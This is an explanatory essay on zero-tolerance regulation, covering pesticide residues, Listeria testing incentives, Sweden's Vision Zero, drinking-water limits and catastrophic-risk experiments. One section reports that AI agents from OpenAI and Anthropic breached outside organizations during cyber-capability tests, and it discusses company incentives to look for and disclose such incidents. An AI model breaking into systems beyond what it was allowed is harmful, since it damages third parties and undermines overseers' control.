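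Some members of Congress want growers to have wider access to chlorpyrifos. The Office of Rep. Fischbach's *Letter to EPA Administrator Zeldin on Chlorpyrifos*, sent after Zeldin took over the agency in 2025, argues that EPA's own assessments support continued use and that growers still lack the access the Eighth Circuit's ruling should have given them. EPA was due to review the insecticide's registration again in 2026, which could lead to another attempt at a ban.

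### A risk limit that was stricter than zero

The 1996 Act replaced an unrealistic zero with a sensible limit on risk, as people often say, but only for carcinogens that concentrate in processed food. It made the limit stricter for almost everything else. On raw crops, EPA could no longer weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks except under the narrow exception. Jim Turner, a lawyer who had written a book on the FDA for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, argued in 1998 that the Delaney Clause had always allowed some carcinogenic residues and that the new standard was more restrictive.

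The Act also weakened the Delaney paradox, mainly by removing riskier old products. In the earlier example, a new fungicide with a cancer risk of five in a million could replace one with a risk of five in 10,000. EPA would still have to refuse the new one, because its risk exceeds one in a million and the exception for benefits covers only existing pesticide tolerances. But EPA would now also have to revoke the old one's tolerance. EPA must give priority to applications for new products that meet the standard and are safer than what farmers already use.

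Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist and co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, thought the clause had long been ignored in practice. In a column that September, Meadows (1996) described how the industry had pressed for generous limits on raw crops so that processed food would stay below them, and how regulators had accepted tests that could miss small residues. She called the end of zero tolerance a "symbolic victory for industry", which had already won the real fight. She added that it was probably just as well that the clause could no longer mislead people into thinking their food was risk-free.

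Her account fits most of the clause's history better than it fits the four years before the 1996 law. *Les v. Reilly* forced EPA to begin enforcing the clause, and that threat allowed environmental groups to trade a ban that covered few pesticides for a law that covered all of them. If the clause had contained a modest numerical limit, the industry would have had much less reason to accept the added safety margin for children or the review of old products.

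The new law's main weakness is that almost every decision requires an estimate. EPA has to judge how sensitive children are, how much of a pesticide reaches drinking water and which pesticides act alike. It may use measured residues and data on how much of a crop farmers actually treat, which avoids the worst exaggerations of the 1987 study but gives companies more numbers to dispute. EPA officials also have to be willing to act on their findings. The agency changed course on chlorpyrifos when the administration changed, and a court had to order it to decide. An automatic ban would not necessarily have been faster, as the FDA's 35-year delay over Red No. 3 shows.

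## Listeria rules and the incentive not to test

Under the Delaney Clause, a company that never tested an old additive for cancer could keep selling it, and missing data protected old pesticides in the same way. A strict rule can also discourage voluntary testing, because a company that finds a violation must recall its product, stop production or report itself. Food companies regularly face this disincentive when deciding whether to test for *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that American regulators do not allow in ready-to-eat food at any detectable level.

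### A model of the choice

Suppose the manager of a frozen-pea factory decides each week whether to test a batch. Let p be the chance that the batch contains Listeria, and assume the test would find it. The test costs t, and a finding costs the company F. If the company does not test, there is a chance q that health officials will later trace a contaminated batch to the factory, which costs the company L. The average cost of each choice is:

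testing = t + pF

not testing = p × q × L

A manager who cares only about money will test when the first figure is lower. The table uses invented numbers, with p at 5% and q at 10%. Under the milder rule, the company may sell peas with a low count of bacteria, so a finding usually means extra cleaning. Under the harsher rule, any finding means a recall, which costs another $200,000 whether the company or the government finds the bacteria.

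| | Low counts allowed | Any finding means a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a test (t) | $500 | $500 |
| Cost of a finding (F) | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| Cost if caught later (L) | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Average cost of testing | $1,500 | $11,500 |
| Average cost of not testing | $5,000 | $6,000 |

The manager tests under the milder rule and stops under the harsher one. A company that tests pays for a recall every time a batch is bad, while one that doesn't test pays for only one bad batch in ten. An extra penalty that applies equally in both cases therefore makes testing less attractive. If p is the chance that a batch is bad and q is the chance that a company that doesn't test has to recall a bad batch, a penalty of x raises the average cost of testing by px but raises the average cost of not testing by only pqx.

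The model leaves out some reasons to test. Managers may not want to make anyone ill, and a company can avoid a recall by holding the batch until the result comes back, although it must still treat, divert or destroy the batch if it is contaminated. The harsher rule also gives the company more reason to keep Listeria out, but a factory that doesn't test will struggle to know where to clean.

### Zero tolerance in the United States

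Listeria lives in soil, water and factory drains, and it can grow in a refrigerator. It causes listeriosis, a rare illness that kills about one patient in six. Most victims are elderly or have weak immune systems, and infection during pregnancy can kill the fetus. Ready-to-eat foods such as sliced ham and soft cheese are the main danger because people eat them without cooking.

The FDA adopted zero tolerance for Listeria in the mid-1980s, during an outbreak from Mexican-style cheese that killed 48 people. *Alternative approaches to the risk management of Listeria monocytogenes in low risk foods* (Farber, Zwietering and colleagues, 2021) explains that dairy tests at the time could detect Listeria but not measure it. The FDA therefore made the detection limit its standard. The agency meant to test ten 25-gram samples, but a typing error reduced the number to two. The US standard therefore became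 no Listeria detected in 50 grams of food, a fifth of the amount the FDA had intended to test.

In 2004, 15 food trade groups asked the FDA to allow up to 100 colony-forming units (roughly, living cells) per gram in foods where Listeria cannot grow, such as frozen or very acidic ones. The FDA proposed this limit in 2008 but dropped it in 2017. By then, new research suggested that small numbers of a virulent strain could harm very vulnerable people, and investigators had linked an outbreak to ice cream. They found Listeria in 99% of the ice cream samples, mostly in small amounts. Farber and colleagues argue that the patients probably fell ill from milkshakes made with the ice cream, in which the bacteria could have multiplied.

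### The European limit and the 2026 change

The European Union allows up to 100 colony-forming units of Listeria per gram in many ready-to-eat foods. Under a zero-tolerance rule applied to a single 25-gram sample, one cell is a violation. That is 0.04 cells per gram, so the European limit is 2,500 times higher.

The risk from Listeria at the European limit depends on who eats the food. *Challenges and opportunities for risk- and systems-based control of Listeria monocytogenes transmission through food* (Belias, Bolten and Wiedmann, 2024) cites estimates that a single cell has between about an 8 in a trillion and a 1 in 100 million chance of making someone ill, depending on the person's age and health. A 100-gram serving at the limit contains 10,000 cells, which implies a risk between about 1 in 13 million and 1 in 10,000. The limit is therefore very safe for most people but much less so for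 the most vulnerable. Foods made for infants or for special medical purposes must have no detectable Listeria, but pregnant women and cancer patients can also buy ordinary foods, such as ham, that only have to meet the general limit.

Europe also has a zero rule for some ordinary foods, and it became stricter on July 1, 2026. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2895* (2024), foods in which Listeria can grow may have a count of up to 100 per gram if the producer can show that they will stay within that limit until the end of their shelf life. Otherwise, laboratories must find no Listeria in any of five 25-gram samples. The zero limit previously applied only until the food left the producer's control, but it now also applies in warehouses and shops. Karin Goodburn, who heads a British trade body for chilled food, warned in Food Manufacture's *Misinformation circulates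 around new EU Listeria rules* (2026) that false claims about the change were circulating. Many of the core requirements stay the same.

The European system rewards producers for researching their food. A producer can show that its food meets the limit by adding a known amount of Listeria to the product and measuring how much it grows during storage. A producer without convincing evidence must meet the zero rule instead. But the system does not directly reward a factory for looking for Listeria on its own machines.

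### Whether zero tolerance discourages testing

In the United States, a company must recall ready-to-eat food that tests positive for Listeria, even if the danger is extremely low, as with sunflower seeds, and nobody has fallen ill. Farber and colleagues call this policy a "very strong disincentive" to test finished food and the surfaces it touches. They say companies would probably test more if a low count in a low-risk food did not lead to a recall. Belias and colleagues likewise warn that some rules may unintentionally reward weak testing.

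These opinions are informed but not fully independent. Two of Farber's co-authors, including Goodburn, worked for food trade bodies, and Wiedmann helped write both articles. Neither article includes a count of the tests that companies avoid, which would be hard to obtain because companies have little reason to publish it.

Better evidence comes from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the Department of Agriculture's meat inspection agency, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. In 2001, FSIS proposed that many factories test food-contact surfaces at a fixed rate, with large factories testing each production line at least four times a month. Some commenters warned that factories already testing more often might cut back for fear of enforcement. In *Control of Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat Meat and Poultry Products* (2003), FSIS agreed that a fixed rate might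 discourage some factories that were making strong efforts, and dropped it.

Testing surfaces matters more than testing the food itself, because Listeria usually appears in food sporadically and in small amounts but can survive for years in a floor crack or a hollow equipment leg. Belias and colleagues describe a dairy factory where swabs from 2024 matched bacteria from patients who fell ill in 2014. By contrast, a large survey of food in American shops found Listeria in less than 1% of samples in each food group. If 0.6% of the packages in a batch are contaminated, testing five of them will detect the contamination only about 3% of the time.

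Chen, Pouillot and Van Doren (2025), in *Modeling the Impact of Between-lot and Within-lot Variability in Listeria monocytogenes Contamination*, simulated what happens when companies test every batch of a food in which Listeria cannot grow and replace those that fail. Even with five or ten samples per batch, the risk to consumers fell only a little. The paper, which two FDA scientists co-wrote, notes that sampling has the important indirect effect of encouraging companies to change how they make food. That effect depends on companies acting on what they find, so a rule that makes them fear positive results could do more damage than the small number of missed batches suggests.

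### The 2003 rule for meat

FSIS had to encourage testing without giving up zero tolerance. In 1998, hot dogs and possibly deli meats from a single factory had caused an outbreak with 101 illnesses, 15 adult deaths and six stillbirths or miscarriages. Another outbreak in 2002 killed eight people and led to recalls of more than 30 million pounds of meat. Using its own model, FSIS estimated that testing surfaces at the proposed minimum rate would reduce Listeria only slightly, and that combining several protections would work much better.

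The 2003 rule let factories choose among three approaches for meat that could pick up Listeria after cooking:

- Kill Listeria after the meat has been exposed, for example with steam or high pressure, and also limit its growth with an ingredient or process.
- Use only one of these protections.
- Rely on cleaning alone.

FSIS takes the fewest samples from factories that use both protections and the most from those that rely on cleaning alone, which must also test food-contact surfaces and explain why their testing is frequent enough. Factories that invest in protections therefore get less attention from inspectors, and they can advertise those protections on the label.

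The agency also treated a positive test for the Listeria family on a surface as a warning. The factory must clean the surface and correct the problem, but the finding alone does not make the meat illegal. Most species in the family are harmless to people, but they thrive in the same places as the dangerous one, *Listeria monocytogenes*. If the factory identifies that species on a surface, food that touched the surface is illegal unless it gets another treatment to kill the bacteria. Factories can therefore test for the whole family and fix a dirty machine without proving that they have broken the law. The drawback is that a manager can avoid learning which species is present.

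The rule appears to have worked. According to Progressive Grocer's *Report Finds Listeria Rule Sparks Major Industry Changes*, FSIS concluded in a review that factories had strengthened their controls and tested more. FSIS was judging its own policy, but the share of its product samples that tested positive for Listeria also fell, from 0.76% in 2003 to less than 0.2% in 2017. Companies could not have produced that decline by testing less, because the government took the samples. FSIS kept the rule with minor changes in 2015.

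This is good evidence that zero tolerance and frequent testing can coexist, but weaker evidence that zero tolerance itself made meat safer, since the rule introduced several other protections at once. The approach may also be hard to copy for fresh produce or raw-milk cheese, which usually have no processing step that kills the bacteria.

### Comparing illness in Europe and America

Americans get listeriosis less often than Europeans. *Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat Foods* (D'Ambrosio, Schirone and Paparella, 2026) reports 3,041 confirmed cases in the European Union in 2024, or 0.69 per 100,000 people. The United States has about 1,250 cases a year, or roughly 0.37 per 100,000. The gap was similar in 2015, when the rates were 0.46 in the European Union and 0.24 in the United States.

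American and European rates have both changed a great deal without a change in the basic limit, so zero tolerance may not explain the difference between them. The European rate rose from 0.42 in 2020 to 0.69 in 2024, before the new rule applied. The American rate fell by 38% between 1996 and 2002, when zero tolerance was already in force. The age of the population also matters. Farber and colleagues cite a projection that changes in the American population alone would raise the rate from 0.25 in 2010 to 0.32 in 2030. Europeans and Americans also eat different foods, and their health agencies do not count cases in exactly the same way.

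A comparison of factories in the same country avoids some of these problems. In Italy, D'Ambrosio and colleagues surveyed 161 establishments, some of which could export pork products to the United States and so had to meet American requirements. They found no significant difference in consumers' exposure to Listeria between the establishments that could export to the United States and those that sold only within the EU. They treat the idea that zero tolerance offers no extra protection as a hypothesis for future research, which seems right, since a survey of this size could miss a modest difference and it covered only one type of food.

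### How to make companies look

A regulator could get the pea factory's manager to start testing again under the harsher rule by raising the chance of getting caught from 10% to about 20%. A fine of more than $5,500 for each skipped test would also be enough, if inspectors always noticed. So would cutting the cost of a finding by more than half when the company reported it.

Since 2013 the US government has sequenced the DNA of the Listeria it collects from patients, so investigators can connect a few scattered illnesses with one factory. They can also use sequencing to show that a strain has survived in a factory for years, which in some countries can lead to a shutdown even if no food has tested positive. Companies therefore take a greater risk by keeping their own samples.

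A company that must test for Listeria can still avoid positive results by choosing when to swab and picking clean surfaces. Government samples are harder to manipulate, so the decline in FSIS's results is convincing. But inspectors cannot test every batch, and they know a factory less well than its staff do. A penalty for not looking works only if someone can define an adequate search. The European rule does this fairly well by making the producer prove how Listeria behaves in its food.

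Aviation has the best-known system for protecting people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the safety lessons. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the fine or license suspension. The waiver does not cover people who cause accidents or commit crimes.

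The system has collected well over a million reports, many about errors that no inspector would have seen. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot show how common an error is, and the system's benefits are hard to separate from those of better aircraft and training. Its design is still useful for a zero rule, because the act remains prohibited while the government gives up the punishment in return for learning what happened.

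### Anthropic's review of its own tests

In July 2026, AI companies faced a similar choice about whether to look for violations. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Anthropic then reviewed its past cyber evaluations. It found that its Claude models had breached three outside organizations in tests dating back to April, and published the finding on July 30, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

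Suppose the law had banned a company from developing frontier AI after any such finding. F and L would then be the same enormous loss, because the company would lose its business whether it found the breach or somebody else did. Testing would cost t + pF on average, and not testing would cost pqF. As long as there was any chance of escaping detection, a company that cared only about money would not do the review, and it would have even less reason to if it already suspected a breach.

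The timing of the real review also fits the model. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, which showed that a victim might expose a breach first. That would have raised Anthropic's estimate of q. But Anthropic also learned from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for, and it may have wanted to prevent further harm or protect its reputation for safety. One case isn't enough to separate these motives, and outsiders would not know about a company that decided not to look.

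Disclosure led both companies to pause some of their work that summer, but no law automatically shut them down. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. This suggests companies will sometimes reveal serious failures when the penalty is limited, though it does not prove they would hide them under a ban. A ban could also have made Anthropic more careful in April, or led an employee to report the breaches if the company kept quiet.

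A rule that allows no breaches could still avoid much of the problem by penalizing a company much more for concealing a breach or failing to search for one than for finding and promptly reporting it. A company that found a breach might have to stop the affected tests, notify the victims and let an outside team check the repairs, but it could keep its right to operate if it reported promptly.

### What AI companies must report

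Current laws require some disclosures, but mostly after serious harm. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in that does little damage might not qualify.

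A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed, gives developers more specific deadlines. They should send an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, usually with a 15-day limit. The EU has postponed its main requirements for those systems until December 2027 or later.

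Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", generally within 15 days of discovering them. Most categories of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the law might not cover a breach like Anthropic's. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

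These deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, so a company that never looks for incidents may never have to report one. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules. But the Act does not expressly require a company to review its old test records, as Anthropic did in July, when a competitor discovers a problem.

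## Vision Zero and drinking-water goals

Unlike the American rule on Listeria, Sweden's zero for road deaths is a long-term goal. Parliament adopted it in October 1997 under the name Vision Zero, and officials plan their work around reachable targets. American drinking-water law does this more formally, setting both a health goal, which is usually zero for a substance that causes cancer, and a legal limit that water suppliers can meet.

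### What Sweden adopted in 1997

Swedish railways and airlines already worked on the premise that no passenger should die. *The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997), an extract from a transport ministry memorandum, reported 5.8 car-driver deaths per billion kilometers in the early 1990s, compared with 0.07 for trains and none for commercial airlines. Engineers had designed the rail and air systems to withstand mistakes, while road safety depended on drivers always making the right decision.

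The memorandum proposed the same premise for roads. It said that traffic deaths and serious injuries "can never be ethically acceptable" and that eventually there should be none. The goal largely excluded minor injuries and vehicle damage. The memorandum set no date or budget, on the grounds that nobody could yet say when Sweden would reach zero or at what cost.

Vision Zero also extended responsibility for safety to the people who design roads and vehicles. Swedish traffic law had required road users to take care but placed no matching duty on designers. Under Vision Zero, road users must still follow the rules, but if they fail to, or if someone is hurt, designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries. The government later declined to make this a general legal duty, so for most roads it rests on professional ethics.

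The designers mainly go by the force a human body can survive. Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero*, worked out what speeds this would allow, assuming that cars are the best available and everyone in them wears a seat belt.

| What can happen on the road | Highest long-term speed |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| A car hits another from the side | 50 km/h |
| Two cars collide head-on | 70 km/h |
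| Neither side-on nor head-on collisions between cars | 100 km/h or more |

The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 50 km/h carries almost three times as much as it does at 30. Under Vision Zero, safety determines how fast traffic may go. A town that wants traffic to go faster than 30 km/h must first separate it from pedestrians, and a country that wants to drive faster has to pay for safer roads and cars.

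### How the goal changes a road

Head-on crashes on fast rural roads were an obvious problem under this scheme. Sweden's best-known answer is the 2+1 road, which has two lanes in one direction and one in the other, with a cable barrier between them. The extra lane switches sides every few kilometers so that drivers in both directions can overtake. Trafikverket (2010), the national transport administration, dates the first one to 1998. Drivers sometimes scrape the barrier but rarely collide with oncoming vehicles. Evaluations by Sweden's road research institute found that deaths on converted roads fell by roughly three-quarters.

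Roundabouts follow the same logic. They tend to have more crashes than junctions with traffic lights, but the crashes happen at lower speeds and kill fewer people. According to the campaign site 30kmh.eu, municipalities have been able to set their own 30 km/h limits in towns since 1998, and Stockholm has applied them to all residential streets since 2004. Changes to vehicles helped too. In one study of 3,000 Swedish drivers, 82% wore seat belts in cars without a seat-belt reminder and 99% in cars with one.

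None of this tells an official how much to do by next year, so parliament also set interim targets.

| Target | Most deaths allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2007 | 270 | Missed: an average of about 460 a year in 2005–07 |
| Sweden, 2020 | 220 | Met: 204 deaths |
| European Union, 2020, applied to Sweden | 133 | Missed |
| Sweden, 2030 | 133 | 203 deaths in 2025 |

The first target failed mainly because Sweden put too few effective measures in place, according to the Swedish Road Administration's *Management by objectives for road safety work* (2008). Parliament had set the target without consulting the organizations that would have to meet it, and they could not tell from a count of deaths what to change. Matts-Åke Belin, who co-wrote the 2008 memorandum, judged in his doctoral thesis that the target was "more or less unrealistic" given past trends.

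The agency therefore proposed targets for conditions on the road that were known to affect deaths. By 2020, for example, 80% of driving on state roads should be within the speed limit, 99% of people in cars should wear seat belts, and 75% of driving on roads with limits above 80 km/h should be on roads that separate opposing traffic. A municipality or a bus company can act more directly on a seat-belt figure than on a national death toll. Trafikverket's *Management by Objectives* describes the yearly routine that followed, in which analysts publish the figures and the organizations involved meet to agree on priorities.

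Sweden met its 2020 target in the first year of the pandemic, when people drove about 9% less than in 2019. But it had come within a few deaths of the target in 2019, so the pandemic doesn't explain much of the success. The 2030 target looks much harder. According to Trafikverket's *Analysis of road safety trends 2022*, it is half the 2017–19 average of 266, or 133 deaths. The ITF, an intergovernmental transport body, calculated the same number for Sweden under the EU's target for 2020. Deaths would have to fall by about 8% a year to get from 203 to 133, compared with an average of about 3.4% a year since 1997. In the government's yearly review of transport goals, *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026), Trafikanalys considers the recent pace too slow to make success likely.

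### How much of the fall came from the policy

Road deaths in Sweden fell from about 540 in 1997 to 203 in 2025, the lowest number since the Second World War, according to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). The death rate per inhabitant has fallen by 71% since 2000. Sweden now has 1.9 road deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with roughly 4.3 in the European Union and more than 11 in the United States.

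Swedish road deaths were already falling before Vision Zero, dropping by 37% between 1989 and 1995. Belin and colleagues attributed this drop mainly to a weak economy, with less growth in traffic and fewer young drivers. Deaths fell by only about 15% in the policy's first decade. The steepest drop came between 2007 and 2010, when Sweden had new speed cameras and revised speed limits but also a recession.

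Great Britain is a useful comparison because it had no national Vision Zero policy for most of the period, although London and Scotland adopted versions of one. Road deaths there fell from about 3,600 in 1997 to 1,556 in 2025, the final figure in Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026).

| Change in road deaths | Sweden | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2010 | −51% | −49% |
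| 2010 to 2025 | −24% | −16% |
| Whole period | −62% | −57% |

Even Sweden's small lead in the first period is doubtful. Sweden has systematically excluded suicides from its count of road deaths only since 2010, and Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025) lists 21 suicides in 2024, fewer than usual. Adding 21 deaths to the 2010 figure would reduce Sweden's fall to about 47%, slightly less than Britain's.

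Britain dropped its numerical targets for road casualties after 2010. Its progress then slowed sharply, while progress in Sweden, which kept its targets, slowed less. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a dated numerical target with someone responsible for meeting it matters at least as much as the long-term goal of zero. *Effectiveness of road safety targets*, a study for Britain's Department for Transport, recommended having both. Comparing Sweden with the rest of the European Union would help less, because the EU now also aims for zero road deaths by 2050 (Polis Network, *EU road deaths decline in 2025, but progress remains slow*, 2026).

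Vision Zero's record is weaker on serious injuries than on deaths. Rosencrantz (2006) found in *Rational policy goals* that serious injuries had stayed at about their 1997 level while deaths fell. Trafikverket counted about 4,600 in 2024, and the number was rising.

Dozens of American cities have also adopted the name, with mixed results. New York started in 2014, after a year with 299 traffic deaths. The number fell to about 200 in 2018, rose above 270 in 2021 and then fell again. Los Angeles promised in 2015 to reach zero by 2025, but its deaths rose from fewer than 200 that year to more than 300 in 2023. San Francisco promised zero by 2024 but had more deaths that year than when it started. National deaths also rose by about a fifth between 2014 and 2024, so the cities were working against a trend that Sweden did not face.

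Hoboken, New Jersey, a dense city of about 60,000, went at least seven years without a traffic death after January 2017. It had redesigned its streets, partly by removing parking near corners so that drivers and pedestrians could see each other. By the rule of three, seven years without a death are still compatible with an average as high as 0.4 deaths a year.

Some cities adopted the slogan without the shift in responsibility. Critics in New York complained that police used Vision Zero to punish minor offenses. They also complained that in 2017 police confiscated more than 900 electric bikes from delivery workers, most of them immigrants, although the bikes caused few injuries. This kind of policing is close to the approach Sweden had abandoned, which treated road users as the problem.

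The safest conclusion is that barriers, lower speeds and better cars save lives, and that Vision Zero gave Swedish engineers a reason to build barriers sooner and in more places. It is unknown how much this contributed to the drop of roughly 340 deaths a year, but Britain's record suggests that most of the drop could have been achieved without a target of zero.

### Whether an unreachable goal is irrational

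Many critics think it makes no sense to pursue a goal that nobody expects to reach. The most serious objection is that trying to reach it could kill people. In his 1999 paper *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?*, Rune Elvik imagined a full program to implement Vision Zero in Norway. It would cut road deaths from about 300 a year to 90, saving 210 lives. But it would also make the country poorer, and poorer people die younger. He estimated that the lost income would cause about 1,355 extra deaths a year, for a net loss of 1,145 lives.

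This result depends heavily on Elvik's estimate of how much lost income leads to one extra death. His estimates ranged from 25 million to 317 million Norwegian kroner, and he used the lowest. The 1,355 deaths he calculated imply a loss of about 34 billion kroner a year. At the highest estimate, the same loss would cause about 107 deaths, and the program would save about 100 lives on balance. The program would break even at around 160 million kroner per death, well inside his range. The link between income and mortality is also uncertain, as he acknowledged, and money spent on barriers is income for the people who build them.

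Elvik claimed only that nobody could rule out a net loss of life, and he was right. His argument is a good objection to the principle, invoked by some supporters, that one must always do everything possible to prevent a road death. It is a much weaker objection to what Sweden did. The 1997 memorandum valued preventing a death at 12.9 million Swedish kronor and said planners could use the figure to assess safety measures. Sweden also spread its spending over decades.

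Elvik also argued, more philosophically, that the aim of minimizing deaths would commit the government to holding a "survival lottery", killing people at random so that their organs could save a larger number of patients. Supporters can reply that they object to deaths caused by a designed road system, which doesn't commit them to minimizing deaths by every possible means.

*Vision Zero* (Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson, 2007) addresses the charge that the policy is irrational. It compares the policy with criteria for rational goals that Rosencrantz had set out the year before, and concludes that the policy is not irrational. To guide action, a goal must be precise, open to evaluation, approachable and motivating. It does not have to be achievable, and people have worked toward liberty and justice for centuries without expecting to finish.

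Vision Zero does best on approachability, since there are always more roads to fix. It is precise about direction and end point but sets no deadline, so it is never too late to succeed. Rosencrantz warned that a government could also replace a missed interim target with an easier one. He left open whether the goal motivates people, which is an empirical question. Research suggests that harder goals produce more effort until they are so far out of reach that people give up.

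The Swedish evidence on this point is mildly reassuring, because officials studied the failure and built a better system after the country missed its first target by a wide margin. Richard Allsop (2016), in *Vision Zero is flawed, but we should harness its spirit*, raised a different worry, that talk of eliminating road deaths distracts from sustaining their current decline. Sweden's yearly reviews are a reasonable safeguard against that distraction, but a city that announces a target of zero deaths without such reviews lacks this safeguard.

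*Ethics and transport safety policy* (2005), Beate Elvebakk's report for the Norwegian research institute TØI, asked whether aiming for zero deaths is ethically better than aiming for as few as possible. She argued that people can only do their best under either goal. In practice, the goals differ in how people regard the deaths that remain. A planner who weighs costs first may regard 200 deaths a year as the right number and stop trying to reduce it. Under Vision Zero, the same 200 deaths are a temporary compromise, and someone has to keep reducing them. Police forces also have limited budgets, but they take this view of manslaughter, and nobody sets them an optimal number of killings.

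### Zero in American drinking water

The Safe Drinking Water Act puts the compromise into law by having EPA set two numbers for most contaminants it regulates. The maximum contaminant level goal is the level at which no known or expected harm to health occurs, with a margin of safety, and water suppliers do not have to meet it. The enforceable limit, called the maximum contaminant level, must generally be as close to the goal as is feasible with the best available treatment, taking cost into account.

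The Safe Drinking Water Act does not require a goal of zero for carcinogens. EPA chose zero for substances likely to cause cancer in people, on the assumption that no dose is free of risk, and it can choose another number if the evidence shows a safe dose. In 1998 it set a goal of zero for chloroform, which forms when suppliers disinfect water with chlorine, even though it accepted evidence that small doses were harmless. A federal appeals court threw out that goal in 2000 because the Act requires EPA to use the best available science, and the agency later set it at 70 parts per billion. Similar evidence did not exempt Red No. 3 from the Delaney Clause.

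EPA's goal for arsenic, which occurs naturally in many wells, is zero, but its limit is ten parts per billion. EPA lowered the limit from 50 in 2001 and gave suppliers until 2006 to comply. It thought three parts per billion was technically feasible, but a 1996 amendment lets it choose a looser limit when the benefits of the strictest feasible one don't justify the cost. In 2001, the National Research Council estimated that water with ten parts per billion of arsenic carries a lifetime risk of bladder and lung cancer above 1 in 1,000. That is more than a thousand times the risk the FDA wanted to call trivial in lipstick dyes. People can do without a dye, but a small town with arsenic in its only well still needs water, and its residents have to pay for the treatment.

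PFOA, a long-lasting industrial chemical once used to make nonstick coatings, shows how the design works as tests improve. In April 2024 EPA set the goal at zero and the limit at four parts per trillion, about the lowest concentration that laboratories across the country could reliably measure. In May 2025 the agency said it would keep the limit but planned to move the compliance deadline from 2029 to 2031.

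Like a pesticide tolerance, the limit is a fixed number, so a more sensitive test does not tighten it. EPA would have to write a new rule to lower it. The Act requires the agency to review its standards every six years, and any revision must protect health at least as well as the old rule. EPA can therefore lower the limit as the science develops, and suppliers have advance notice of each change.

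This arrangement is coherent and enforceable, because an inspector never has to decide whether water contains no arsenic. But the goal may have very little effect. The arsenic limit has not changed since 2001, although the goal is still zero and a lower limit was feasible even then. When a goal has no deadline, someone has to keep asking why the legal limit is still so far above it.

### A harm that can happen only once

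Both systems use evidence from people who have already been hurt, but human extinction would leave no one to learn from it. One of the ethical rules Tingvall and Haworth listed for designers is that every death or serious injury must lead to steps that prevent a similar one. Much of the evidence on arsenic comes from Taiwanese villagers who drank contaminated well water for decades.

The path toward zero also matters more. Suppose an activity has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction this year, and regulators reduce the yearly chance by 3.4% a year, the average rate at which Swedish road deaths have fallen. Adding up the chances for all future years gives

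0.001 × (1 + 0.966 + 0.966² + …) = 0.001 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 0.03

or about a 3% chance that it ever happens. If the yearly chance stayed at 1 in 1,000, extinction would become almost certain in the long run, so steady progress toward zero is worth a great deal. But the total is still about 30 times the first year's risk. Halving the starting risk would halve it, and so would doubling the rate of decline. The goal of zero settles neither number. They come from the interim limits, which on Swedish roads have been missed and replaced.

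Sweden's targets for road conditions would carry over to catastrophic risks better than its death count, because officials can measure road conditions before anyone dies. But the share of traffic on separated roads is a useful measure only because researchers know from thousands of crashes how barriers affect deaths. For an accident that has never happened, researchers would have to infer that link from theory or from smaller accidents, which may have different causes. A nuclear plant with few worker injuries, for example, can still be at risk of a meltdown.

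The legal limit based on feasibility is the most doubtful part to copy. It makes sense for water because people have to drink, just as most Swedes in 1997 could not simply stop using roads. An activity that has not started can be delayed, yet a feasibility rule would allow it even if its safest feasible version carried a 1% chance of extinction. Vision Zero's speed rule is a better model. If designers can't make a road safe at 100 km/h, they should lower the speed until a crash is survivable, or keep cars off the road if no speed is low enough.

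## Physics experiments that might have ended the world

A scientific experiment, unlike traffic or tap water, can be put off until someone has shown that it is safe. Physicists faced that task before the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and before the start-up of two particle colliders, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and at CERN, near Geneva. Each time, somebody had suggested a way the experiment might kill everyone on Earth. No regulator had set a limit for such a risk, so the physicists and their managers decided for themselves what was safe enough.

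### Igniting the atmosphere

By 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried that an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and ignite the surrounding air, until the fire spread around the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that several physicists studied the problem and concluded that this could not happen.

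Emil Konopinski did much of the work and set out the argument in a 1946 report with Marvin and Teller. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would heat the air with how fast the hot air would radiate energy away. The reaction could spread only if the heating was faster. They did not know how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed the worst case, that nuclei react whenever they collide. Even then, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than those under consideration could produce them.

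The three physicists gave no probability of disaster. The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found their argument convincing, but noted that they had called for further work and had left open a "distant probability" that the fire could spread in some more complicated way.

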